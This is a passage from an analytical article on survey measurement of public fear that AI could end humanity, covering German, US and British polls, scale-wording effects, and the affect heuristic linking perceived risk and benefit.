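Acceptance and fear ratings are also hard to compare when the statements differ in strength. *Medical students' AI literacy and attitudes towards AI* (Laupichler, Aster and colleagues, 2024) compared them among 377 German students, who answered a seven-point version in late 2023. The students seemed more accepting of AI than fearful of it. But "AI will benefit humankind" is a mild statement, while "AI will destroy humankind" is extreme. Someone who thinks AI will do more harm than good could still agree with the first, since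 even a harmful technology has benefits, and reject the second. We would therefore expect higher acceptance ratings partly because of the wording.

Scores close to the midpoint are also easy to misread, because a mixture of frightened and unworried people can produce the same average as a group of indifferent people. Nagel and colleagues describe their participants as "indifferent" about fear of AI because the average was 2.87 and 3 stood for "neither nor". But the standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically are from the average, was 0.81 on a scale only four points from end to end, so many participants were not close to 3. Some of those who did choose 3 may have meant that they didn't know.

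What came earlier in the survey could also have influenced ATAI scores. Sindermann and colleagues first showed their German and Chinese participants an introduction to AI in daily life and pictures of products such as self-driving cars and the voice assistant Siri. To test whether this mattered, they ran a control survey in China that left out the introduction and did not describe the products as AI. The fear score was 3.99, compared with 4.24 in the main Chinese sample, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the control survey had only 82 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect of up to about half a point.

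### The German survey and its percentages

Brauner and colleagues published a separate average for the extinction question. Their survey, released in December 2024, had 1,100 participants with a median age of 51. Each participant rated 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71 that completed the phrase "In 10 years, AI …". One of the 71 was "destroys humanity". On average, about 232 people rated each statement.

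Participants rated every statement on six-point scales between two opposite descriptions. The scales covered expectancy (will not happen or will happen), risk (low or high), benefit (useless or useful) and overall value (negative or positive). The researchers left a fifth rating, harm to society, out of the analysis because it matched the risk rating so closely.

The team then converted the six positions to a scale from −100% to +100%. On this scale "destroys humanity" has an expectancy of −19.8%. This number is neither a probability nor a share of people, despite the percent sign. It is the distance from the scale midpoint, which lies at 3.5 on the original scale, and reversing the conversion gives

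$$3.5 + 2.5 \times (-0.198) \approx 3.0$$

The average answer was about 3 on a scale from 1 (will not happen) to 6 (will happen). The scale had no middle option, so people with no opinion had to lean one way or the other.

On average, participants doubted that AI would destroy humanity within ten years, but they didn't treat the idea as absurd. They gave extinction almost the same expectancy score as AI being humorous (−18.0%) and AI making many people wealthier (−18.4%). Nine statements scored lower than extinction, including that AI will create many jobs (−30.5%) and that it will help us have better relationships (−46.3%).

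The German participants thought AI was more likely to reach a point where it "can no longer be controlled by humans" than to destroy humanity. Loss of control had an expectancy of +18.1%, or about 4 on the six-point scale. Yahoo/YouGov's American respondents also found loss of control more likely than destruction. Someone can consistently expect the first without the second, because people could lose control of AI and survive, or lose control within ten years and die later. But the German averages come largely from different people. Each participant rated 15 random statements, so only about 46 would have rated both, and comparing the averages doesn't show how many expect one outcome without the other.

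### Different answers with the same average

An average of 3.0 could come from any of the four invented groups below. Columns 1 to 6 show the percentage of people who chose each position.

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | On the "will happen" side | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubters | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Two camps | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 3.0 | 40% | 2.4 |
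| Hesitant majority | 33 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 67% | 1.4 |
| Wide spread | 20 | 20 | 24 | 19 | 10 | 7 | 3.0 | 36% | 1.5 |

In the first group, nobody expects AI to destroy humanity. In the second, 40% are as sure as the scale allows that it will happen within ten years. In the third, two thirds lean towards expecting extinction, but the average is still on the "will not happen" side because the remaining third hold the opposite view firmly enough to pull it down.

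The paper doesn't report how many people chose each position for "destroys humanity". It does contain a clue about how much people typically disagreed. Across all the statements, individual expectancy ratings have a standard deviation of 66.7%. Some of that arises because certain statements are more believable than others, and the averages of the 71 statements have a standard deviation of about 29%. Variation of this kind adds up in squares, so what remains within a typical statement is

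$$\sqrt{66.7^2 - 29^2} \approx 60\%$$

or 1.5 points on the six-point scale. If equal numbers of people had chosen each of the six positions, the figure would be 1.7, so people disagreed widely about a typical statement.

Unless "destroys humanity" was a very unusual item, this rules out the possibility that everyone gave the same mildly doubtful answer, and makes two extreme camps unlikely. Some participants very probably chose the "will happen" side. The standard deviation can't show whether they were a minority or a majority, because it is nearly the same for the hesitant majority and the wide spread. The wide spread looks more natural, since people's answers rarely fall on just two positions, but that is a guess. Counting the answers at each of the six positions in Brauner and colleagues' public raw data would settle the question.

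Chance is a smaller problem, because luck alone is unlikely to have pushed the average below the midpoint. With 232 raters and a standard deviation of 60%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which puts the expectancy between −28% and −12%. This assumes that the online pool behaves like a random sample. "Considers humans as a threat" has an expectancy of −11.6%, about 8 points higher, but a gap of that size between two statements could easily be due to chance.

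### Ratings that are hard to take literally

Participants' other ratings of the same statements are stranger. The table shows a selection, with some of the statements reworded.

| In 10 years, AI … | Expectancy | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −19.8% | +42.3% | −29.4% | −43.4% |
| escapes human control | +18.1% | +57.2% | −23.8% | −45.8% |
| is misused by criminals | +67.7% | +68.4% | −27.0% | −66.1% |
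| makes decisions about our death | −33.3% | +50.5% | −43.2% | −51.4% |
| leads to personal loneliness | +25.9% | +39.8% | −29.8% | −43.5% |
| independently writes news | +55.5% | +50.3% | −4.3% | −23.2% |
| threatens my private future | −15.8% | +14.2% | −15.6% | −26.2% |
| produces valuable art that people buy | +14.8% | −11.2% | −37.6% | −16.0% |

Taken literally, the ratings mean that participants considered the destruction of humanity less risky than what 27 other statements described, including criminal misuse of AI and AI writing the news. They also rated the end of humanity about as bad as personal loneliness and slightly less useless than AI art. The difference from art could be due to chance, but it would be odd even if participants had rated the two equally useless.

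Many participants may have rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as low because they thought it would not happen and did not imagine it happening before they rated it. The statement "threatens my private future" supports this explanation. Anyone who imagined it coming true should have found it risky almost by definition, yet its risk rating is only +14.2%, and people on average did not expect it to happen. The low rating for extinction should not be taken to mean that Germans consider extinction only moderately bad.

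But low expectancy can't be the whole explanation. Participants thought AI was even less likely to decide about our death than to destroy humanity, yet they rated AI deciding about our death as riskier. Across all 71 statements, expectancy was not significantly related to the risk ratings.

The scales may also have lowered the score. A catastrophe is much worse than useless, so a participant who wanted to express horror had no suitable position on the scale from "useful" to "useless". It is easier to call AI art useless. The risk scale was meant to measure risk to the participant personally. Criminals with AI tools could steal someone's savings next week, and that danger may feel more personal than one to humanity as a whole.

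This explains less about the value ratings, because a scale from negative to positive suits extinction well. The destruction of humanity was rated −43.4%, or about 2.4 on the six-point scale, where 1 was the most negative choice. Careless answers explain at most part of the gap between this rating and −100%. If everyone who paid attention had chosen −100%, and the rest had clicked at random and averaged zero, 57% of the answers would have to be random. But the rating for criminal misuse was −66.1%, which would be impossible if more than 34% of answers were random. Statements were assigned randomly, so carelessness should have affected both ratings about equally. Even if 34% of answers were random, attentive participants would have averaged only about −66% for the destruction of humanity.

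So many people who were paying attention must have given extinction a milder rating than its literal meaning deserves. The research reviewed by Meier and Song also suggests that participants would have rated extinction at or near the top for risk if they had pictured everyone dying, because it is so severe. "Destroys humanity" may have sounded to many of them like a line from a film, while loneliness and crime brought to mind things they had seen.

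Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures "heuristic evaluations", meaning quick judgements by rule of thumb, "instead of cognitively demanding thorough assessments". Participants did answer quickly. They gave 75 ratings, five for each of fifteen statements, and the median participant finished the whole questionnaire in 9.8 minutes. That is less than eight seconds per rating, even before subtracting time for the questions about personality and background. The researchers removed anyone who took less than a third of the median time, but a person who barely passed that test averaged under three seconds per rating.

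Quick ratings are still worth collecting, because Brauner and colleagues found strong, systematic patterns in them and first impressions can affect which technologies people accept. But a few seconds is very little time to forecast whether humanity will survive the next ten years, and participants rated expectancy in the same rapid series that produced the strange ratings for risk and benefit. So the −19.8% is better evidence that extinction by AI sounded somewhat unlikely to Germans in 2024 than that they had considered the danger and dismissed it. The +18.1% for loss of control came from equally quick judgements, so it is no better as evidence of considered fear.

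## How answers vary over time, between countries and between groups

The German survey measured opinion in one country at one time. Pollsters can find out whether fear of extinction is growing only by asking similar samples the same question for years. Such long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare, according to Our World in Data, a website that publishes research and data on global problems. The most useful series on extinction is from YouGov, which since April 2023 has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth".

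### YouGov's question since 2023

YouGov first asked this question in a one-day poll in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated it in another that November. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the result from late 2024. YouGov (2025) gives two figures for 2025, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) gives the figures for spring 2026.

| Date | US sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total concerned | Not sure |
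|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% | 13% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% | 11% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% | – |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% | – |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% | – |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% | 18% |

The wording of the question barely changed between 2023 and 2026, so the main doubts concern chance and the way YouGov ran the polls. When two separate polls have margins of error *m*₁ and *m*₂, the margin for the change between them is √(*m*₁² + *m*₂²). YouGov puts the margin for spring 2026 at 3.8 points after allowing for weighting. If the late 2024 poll had the same margin, the margin for the change is

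$$\sqrt{3.8^2+3.8^2}\approx 5.4$$

The rise from 36% to 45% is well beyond that, but the rise from 43% to 45% and the difference between 46% in April 2023 and 45% three years later are not. So the series shows a dip and a recovery. A writer can truthfully say that fear of extinction rose nine points in 16 months, starting in late 2024, or that it hasn't changed in three years, starting in April 2023.

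Changes in method may partly explain the dip. The 2023 polls each took one day, and the first had only three questions. The 2025 and 2026 surveys covered AI at much greater length. The spring 2026 questionnaire had 85 questions, and the one on extinction was the last of the 30 that YouGov published, after questions about harmful weapons and deadly force. But YouGov's check in April 2023 got the same 46% from a different questionnaire, so the change of format probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 43% to 36%.

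Between November 2023 and spring 2026, the share of Americans who were concerned rose by two points, while the share who were not concerned fell by nine, from 47% to 38%. Most of the difference was a rise in "not sure" answers. Some people may have become less confident that the danger is imaginary without becoming worried about it, or they may have answered "not sure" because they were tired after dozens of questions.

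### The split between liberals and conservatives

Between 2023 and September 2026, YouGov found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, a 19-point rise would be about twice what chance could easily produce.

A large change in one group can be hard to see in the national total. If liberals make up about a quarter of US adults, a 19-point rise among them adds just under five points to the total. A fall of a few points among everyone else would hide that increase.

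It isn't clear when the gap between liberals and conservatives opened. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. The four-point difference between the parties could easily be due to chance. But many Democrats call themselves moderates, so a wide gap between liberals and conservatives could have existed by then without showing up fully in the party figures. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, by 46% to 37%.

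A different question soon afterwards produced a much wider gap between the parties. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Those risks could include job losses and deepfakes, so the result doesn't show that Republicans had become less worried about extinction.

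These figures don't show why liberals changed their answers. People often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians and commentators they already trust, and liberals and conservatives may have heard different messages. Ideology may also be linked to views of AI more generally. In Britain, the social research institute NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views tended to see more benefit in a range of AI applications. Such a link can't be the whole explanation in the United States, because conservatives there were no less worried about extinction than liberals in 2023.

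### General concern can move separately

Pew Research Center has the best-known measure of American unease about AI, which is much broader than YouGov's. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the results.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
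|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. After that, Pew's figure stayed within two points, while YouGov's fell and then rose again. YouGov had not asked its question earlier, so it's impossible to say whether fear of extinction also jumped in 2023.

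Comparing age groups shows more clearly how far the two measures can differ. The 2023 YouGov figures in the table below come from its April poll of 1,000 citizens.

| Age group | Pew: more concerned than excited, 2023 | Pew, 2026 | YouGov: concerned AI will end the human race, April 2023 | YouGov, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 42% | 55% | 60% | 43% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 30% | 44% |

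Adults under 30 became much more uneasy about AI in daily life, but fewer of them were concerned about extinction. Among people aged 65 and over, general unease hardly changed, while concern about extinction rose by 14 points. If YouGov's age groups in 2023 had about 200 people each, chance could explain changes of up to about 12 points, and both of YouGov's changes are larger. The different questionnaire in 2023 may explain part of these changes, but YouGov's much larger poll that month also found older people less concerned.

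The divergence arises partly because people can worry about AI for many reasons unrelated to extinction. Pew found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. A 24-year-old who can't find a first job may become much more hostile to AI and still think extinction is science fiction. Her grandfather may not use AI but be alarmed by a television interview about superintelligence.

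Pew's question also measures the balance between concern and excitement. Someone can move from "equally" to "more concerned than excited" by losing interest in chatbots, without any new fear. And someone who is already more concerned than excited will give the same answer even if they become much more afraid.

People's fears about AI don't all rise and fall together. In YouGov surveys, the share of American workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026. It stayed flat while concern about extinction rose nine points from its low. The share of respondents who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, while concern about extinction barely changed. It then rose to 47% in June, by which time concern about extinction had also risen.

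### The warnings of September 2026

Several of the highest figures date from September 2026, when the danger received unusual publicity. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Express Tribune said Politico's poll followed warnings from industry figures. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a series of warnings that same week.

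The warnings may have raised the figures, but showing this would require polls that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after them. YouGov's last full reading before September was in spring, and any change over the following five months would also include the effects of other events. The rise from 36% to 43% between late 2024 and June 2025 came more than a year before the warnings, so they cannot explain it.

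Conservatives were no more concerned in September 2026 than in 2023, even though the warnings were national news. If the warnings raised concern, either they affected liberals far more than conservatives, or something else lowered concern among conservatives at the same time.

Earlier waves of publicity had mixed effects. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* came out during the British government's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, in a week when newspapers were full of warnings about the risk to humanity's survival. It found that 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned that risk, compared with 17% a few months earlier. About half the public still thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. Fear could have grown without changing these answers, though, because the question measured only what came to mind first.

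### Britain

Publicity may have had more effect on answers to another British question, which YouGov had been asking since 2016 and which let people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov (2023) reported that the share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and then to 17% in 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared and prominent researchers had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. No other cause gained support over those last 15 months. Yet Britons were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

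The percentage is lower when people have to think of AI themselves. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked respondents to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI. The gap between 9% and 17% is roughly what one would expect if a list reminds people of dangers they wouldn't have thought of, although Rethink Priorities also limited its question to the next 100 years and surveyed people a year later.

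In December 2025, 75% of 1,287 UK adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Another 20% were not very or not at all concerned. In spring 2026, 45% of Americans were concerned, but they were asked about AI causing the end of the human race, not about a possible threat. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans about a possible threat to human survival, 73% were concerned, which suggests that wording accounts for much of the apparent gap between the two countries. The British poll was also taken nine months before the September warnings, so the warnings aren't needed to explain a figure this high.

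In September 2026 YouGov (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The answers can't extend either of the earlier British series, because the question is different and a person who puts the chance at only 3% might still call it realistic. King's College London (2026) found in April that the British public was more negative than positive about AI in general, with many people unsure or undecided.

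### Other countries

Most countries have no comparable survey question about extinction. Pollsters more often ask whether AI is good or bad overall. In Australia, the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64% thought the potential risks to society outweighed the benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Pew's measure of general concern in the United States hardly changed over the same two years. The Australian figures don't measure how many people think AI will end humanity, because someone worried about scams and unemployment could give the same answer.

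Nationally representative results on extinction are especially hard to find outside Western countries. The closest substitutes are studies with small samples or questions about AI in general. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared convenience samples of 52 people in Germany and 60 in China, using the same 71 statements as the larger German survey. The Chinese participants were more optimistic about AI's benefits to society, and the Germans were generally more cautious.

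The study is far too small to compare the two countries on extinction. Each person again rated only 15 statements, so an average statement had about 60 × 15 / 71 ≈ 13 Chinese raters and 11 German ones. If individual answers vary as much as they did in the larger survey, with a standard deviation of about 60 percentage points, the margin of error for the difference between the two countries is

$$1.96\times 60\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{13}+\frac{1}{11}}\approx 48$$

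A difference of 40 points on "destroys humanity" could therefore be pure chance.

Optimism about AI in general is also a poor guide to fear. Brauner and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Sindermann and colleagues in which Chinese participants accepted AI more than Germans did but showed no matching difference in fear. They also describe a survey by Kelley and colleagues (2021) of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Worry was common in the United States, Canada and Australia, and excitement was common in India, Brazil and Nigeria, while South Koreans stressed AI's usefulness. That survey predates ChatGPT, and excitement about AI doesn't show whether a person thinks it could end the human race.

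Translation can affect answers even when countries use the same questionnaire. English speakers use "concerned" for anything from mild interest to real anxiety. A Chinese translator must choose between words such as *dānxīn*, which means to worry, and *guānxīn*, which is closer to caring about something. *Dānxīn* would probably produce lower figures. Similarly, a translation of "destroy humanity" may suggest killing everyone more or less strongly than the English does.

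People in different countries also use survey scales differently, whatever the subject. Some favour the ends of a scale and others the middle, and acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever it says, is more common in some places. Suppose that 30% of people in two countries really believe AI will destroy humanity. In one country 10% of respondents agree with every statement, and in the other 2% do. The agreement item then gives

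$$0.90\times 30\%+10\%=37\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.98\times 30\%+2\%\approx 31\%$$

so the first country looks six points more fearful although beliefs are the same. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing differences *within* each country, such as how much more people agree that AI will cost jobs than that it will destroy humanity. Someone who agrees with everything adds equally to both figures. But this can't correct a sample that leaves people out, and in countries where many people are offline, an internet panel tends to miss the poor and the rural.

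### Sex, education and knowledge

Within the United States, the total share who are concerned about extinction varied surprisingly little between groups in spring 2026.

| Group | Very concerned | Total concerned | Not concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 16% | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| Women | 20% | 46% | 35% | 20% |
| College degree | 14% | 43% | 48% | 10% |
| No degree | 20% | 46% | 32% | 22% |
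| White | 14% | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Black | 25% | 45% | 32% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 47% | 28% | 26% |

The differences are larger in the other columns. Black and Hispanic Americans were almost twice as likely as white Americans to be very concerned, though YouGov reached only about 150 people in each of those two groups. Graduates were much more likely to say they were not concerned, and people without a degree were more likely to be unsure. Among those with an opinion, 47% of graduates and 59% of people without a degree were concerned, so the two groups look similar only when people who were unsure are included.

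People who say they know more about AI tend to be more concerned, the opposite of the pattern for education. Nanji reports that in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of the whole sample. YouGov found a similar pattern for use in April 2023, when 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

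These results don't fit well with the idea that fear of extinction comes from ignorance, but they don't show that learning about AI makes people afraid either. People who are already afraid may read more about it. Age could also explain part of the link between AI use and concern in 2023, because young adults were twice as likely as the over-65s to be concerned and probably used AI more. And people who say they know a great deal about AI may not. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

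The opt-in respondents who say yes to almost anything could produce the same pattern, because they might claim to know a great deal about AI, to use it very often and to be very concerned. A fairly small number of them could create a visible link between knowledge and fear, especially if few honest respondents claim to know a great deal.

Knowing which groups a person belongs to does little to predict how concerned they are about AI. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, used a statistical model to predict people's concern about AI from their demographic and other characteristics. The model explained only 8% of the variance in concern scores. Only being a woman and being spiritual had more than a negligible effect, and both effects were very modest.

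The model explains 8% of the variance, so its predictions are barely better than guessing the average for everyone. Its typical error is √(1 − 0.08), or about 96%, as large as the error from guessing the average. Random noise in people's answers would also lower the variance explained, so the characteristics may matter a little more than the 8% suggests.

A low figure of this kind can coexist with a large gap between groups. Take two groups of equal size, one with 61% concerned and the other with 44%, like YouGov's liberals and conservatives in 2026. The average is 52.5%, and each group is 8.5 points away from it. The share of the variance that group membership explains is

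$$\frac{0.085^2}{0.525\times 0.475}\approx 0.029$$

or about 3%. A gap of 17 points makes a striking headline, but 39% of the more worried group still isn't concerned and 44% of the less worried group is.

Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern, which seems to conflict with YouGov's result, but both could be right. Clearer Thinking asked about 16 worries, so a split over extinction might not show up in the overall result. A modest sample could also miss a gap that explains only about 3% of the variance.

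## How fear relates to beliefs about benefit and trust

People's views of AI's benefits predict how risky they think it is much better than their age or gender do. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, people who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk. The correlation between their average benefit and risk ratings was −0.639, which corresponds to about 41% of the variance in risk ratings (0.639²). Age and gender together explained about 4% of that variance.

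If this link exists because people judge a technology's dangers by how much they like it, their answers to extinction questions, whether low or high, may show only how much they like AI.

### Why useful things seem safe

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people who rate an activity or technology as high in risk tend to rate it as low in benefit, and vice versa. In reality, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because societies tolerate dangerous things that are useful, such as cars, and tend to ban dangerous things that are useless. Alhakami and Slovic concluded that people confuse risk and benefit, and that this confusion is related to their overall opinion of the activity. People who liked an activity tended to call its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the reverse.

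In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed the affect heuristic as an explanation. This is a mental shortcut in which people judge something by whether it feels good or bad. When someone uses it to judge nuclear power, the words bring to mind images that carry good or bad feelings. The person bases their judgments of both risk and benefit on the overall feeling, rather than separately weighing possible accidents and the value of the electricity.

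People should be most likely to use the shortcut when a question is hard and they have little time. Whether AI will destroy humanity is a very hard question, and people often answer it in a few seconds.

### Experiments on the affect heuristic

Finucane and colleagues first tested whether hurrying people strengthens the link. They asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars and chemical plants. Half had about five seconds for each rating before the computer started beeping, and the others had no time limit. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students. The average correlation was −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 in the hurried group and +0.07 in the other.

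The result fits the theory, but the groups were small, and even the unhurried students answered quickly, taking about 5.5 seconds per rating compared with 4.4 in the hurried group. Either feeling pressured matters more than the extra second, or chance produced part of the difference.

The second experiment is more informative because it changed what people believed. About 220 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. The texts described high benefits for one group, low benefits for another, high risks for a third and low risks for a fourth.

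After students read a text about nuclear power's good safety record, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average benefit rating also rose from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the text didn't mention nuclear power's usefulness. Similarly, students who read only about a technology's high benefits then rated its risks lower, and this was true for all three technologies.

Many individuals didn't follow the pattern. The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the trials. In those trials, the other rating moved as the theory predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same 31%, and moved the opposite way 23%.

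In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The negative link held up, except that people who read that a technology had few benefits did not come to see it as riskier. This may reflect sensible reasoning, since a technology that governments allow despite its small benefits may not be very dangerous.

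If the same holds for AI, reports of medical breakthroughs could make people less afraid of AI, while reports that AI is overhyped might not make them more afraid. But the experiments covered familiar technologies and their risks in general, so applying the results to fear of human extinction is a guess.

### Other explanations for the link

Efendic and colleagues stress that their experiment doesn't show that feelings cause the link. Several other explanations could account for at least part of it.

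Some technologies really are both safer and more useful than others. Vaccines are safer and more useful than cigarettes, so even perfectly accurate ratings of a list containing both could show a negative correlation between risk and benefit. When Finucane and colleagues left out cigarettes and solar power, the correlation between the items' average risk and benefit ratings in the unhurried group weakened from −0.75 to −0.62.

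Differences between people's situations, unlike differences between items, can explain why people who rate the *same* item disagree in this way. AI may save a radiologist hours of work and take away half of an illustrator's commissions. If both rate AI's benefits and its risk to them personally, as the German survey asked, their honest ratings of benefit and risk will be negatively correlated. This explanation should matter less for extinction, which would kill both of them.

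Another possibility is that people who are asked how beneficial nuclear power is report its benefits minus its harms. Finucane and colleagues thought their second experiment was evidence against this, because each text described only risks or only benefits. But someone who subtracts harms from benefits would still give a higher benefit rating after learning that the harms are smaller, so the experiment doesn't rule this out.

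A wish to appear consistent could have a similar effect. Someone who has just called AI very useful may feel awkward calling it very dangerous in the next answer, even if they believe both.

Finally, the layout of a questionnaire can create a correlation by itself. Suppose "low risk" and "useful" are both on the left of the screen. Participants who carelessly click straight down the left will seem to find AI safe and useful, and those who click down the right will seem to find it dangerous and useless. If "useless" is on the left instead, careless clicking will make a real correlation look weaker. The two papers on the German survey list the ends of the benefit scale in opposite orders, so it isn't clear whether careless clicking would have strengthened or weakened the correlation of −0.639.

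### Risk, benefit and overall value in Germany

The later of those papers, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compares the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) averaged each person's ratings across the 15 statements that person saw and examined how the averages were related.

| | Public (1,100) | AI experts (119) |
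|---|---|---|
| Correlation of risk with benefit | −0.639 | −0.295 |
| Correlation of risk with overall value | −0.749 | −0.418 |
| Correlation of benefit with overall value | +0.869 | +0.712 |
| Weight of risk in overall value | −0.361 | −0.195 |
| Weight of benefit in overall value | +0.703 | +0.623 |
| Variance in overall value explained | 82% | 55% |

The weights come from a regression that predicts how positively a person rates AI overall from their risk and benefit ratings together. The paper treats them as standardised, which means that they give the change in overall value, in standard deviations, when one rating rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. One can check this for the public, because the three correlations determine the standardised weights. For benefit,

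$$\frac{0.869-(-0.749)(-0.639)}{1-0.639^2}\approx 0.66$$

and the same calculation for risk gives about −0.33. These are slightly smaller than the published weights, but either way benefit counts about twice as much as risk. A survey that asks Germans whether AI is good or bad overall will therefore learn more about how useful they find it than about how dangerous they think it is.

Risk and benefit were much less closely linked among the experts. Perhaps people who know a subject well can judge its risks and benefits separately, while others rely on a general impression. But the experts were a small group of volunteers, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, so they may differ from the public in other ways too.

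Age and familiarity with AI explain very little of the link among the public. Older people saw more risk (a correlation of +0.197) and less benefit (−0.182), which would produce some negative correlation even if nothing else did. Removing the part due to age gives

$$\frac{-0.639-(0.197)(-0.182)}{\sqrt{(1-0.197^2)(1-0.182^2)}}\approx -0.63$$

which is almost the same as before. Doing this for people's self-reported readiness to use AI instead of age gives −0.62.

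None of these figures is specific to the item "destroys humanity". Almost four in five participants never rated it, and those who did also rated 14 other statements. The −0.639 therefore mostly reflects opinions about other subjects, such as jobs, medicine and surveillance.

The correlation also concerns how risky people found the statements, not how likely they thought them. People who expected more of the statements to come true saw slightly more risk (+0.212) and slightly more benefit (+0.143), and their overall opinion of AI was no better or worse than other people's. Liking AI could still affect predictions of extinction, because the list mixed good and bad outcomes. People who liked AI could have expected more of the good ones and fewer of the bad ones, which would cancel out in the average.

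### Acceptance and fear on attitude scales

Studies that use the ATAI, the five-item attitude scale, are consistent with the German survey. When its developers tested it in Germany, China and the UK, people who scored higher on acceptance tended to score lower on fear. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version* adapted two similar questionnaires about language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in a study of 576 Chinese users. The acceptance and fear items again formed separate groups.

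Researchers disagree about whether acceptance and fear are two separate attitudes. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, argue that scales of this kind may split one attitude into its positive and negative ends. If they are right, we learn very little from the negative correlation, just as we would learn little from finding that people who call a room hot rarely call it cold. Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, instead emphasise that the public is ambivalent about AI. An ambivalent person can score high on both acceptance and fear, which a single score would hide.

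The ATAI has trouble settling the matter because it consists entirely of agreement items, so acquiescence raises the scores for acceptance *and* fear and makes the two look less opposed than they are. Suppose the true correlation is −0.5, and a tendency to agree adds the same amount to both of a person's scores. If that tendency varies between people by a quarter as much as the real attitudes do (measured as variance), the observed correlation is

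$$\frac{-0.5+0.25}{1+0.25}=-0.2$$

So the true negative correlation could be strong even if the one measured with the ATAI is weak. Stein and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in their 12-item scale by mixing favourable and unfavourable statements and combining the answers into a single score.

### Trust in AI, in companies and in government

Someone can trust a chatbot's answers but distrust the company that made it, or distrust both and count on the government to control them. Each kind of trust could make extinction seem less likely for a different reason. A person who trusts AI systems may think they will behave well. One who trusts AI companies may expect them to notice dangers in time, and one who trusts the government may expect it to step in if the companies don't.

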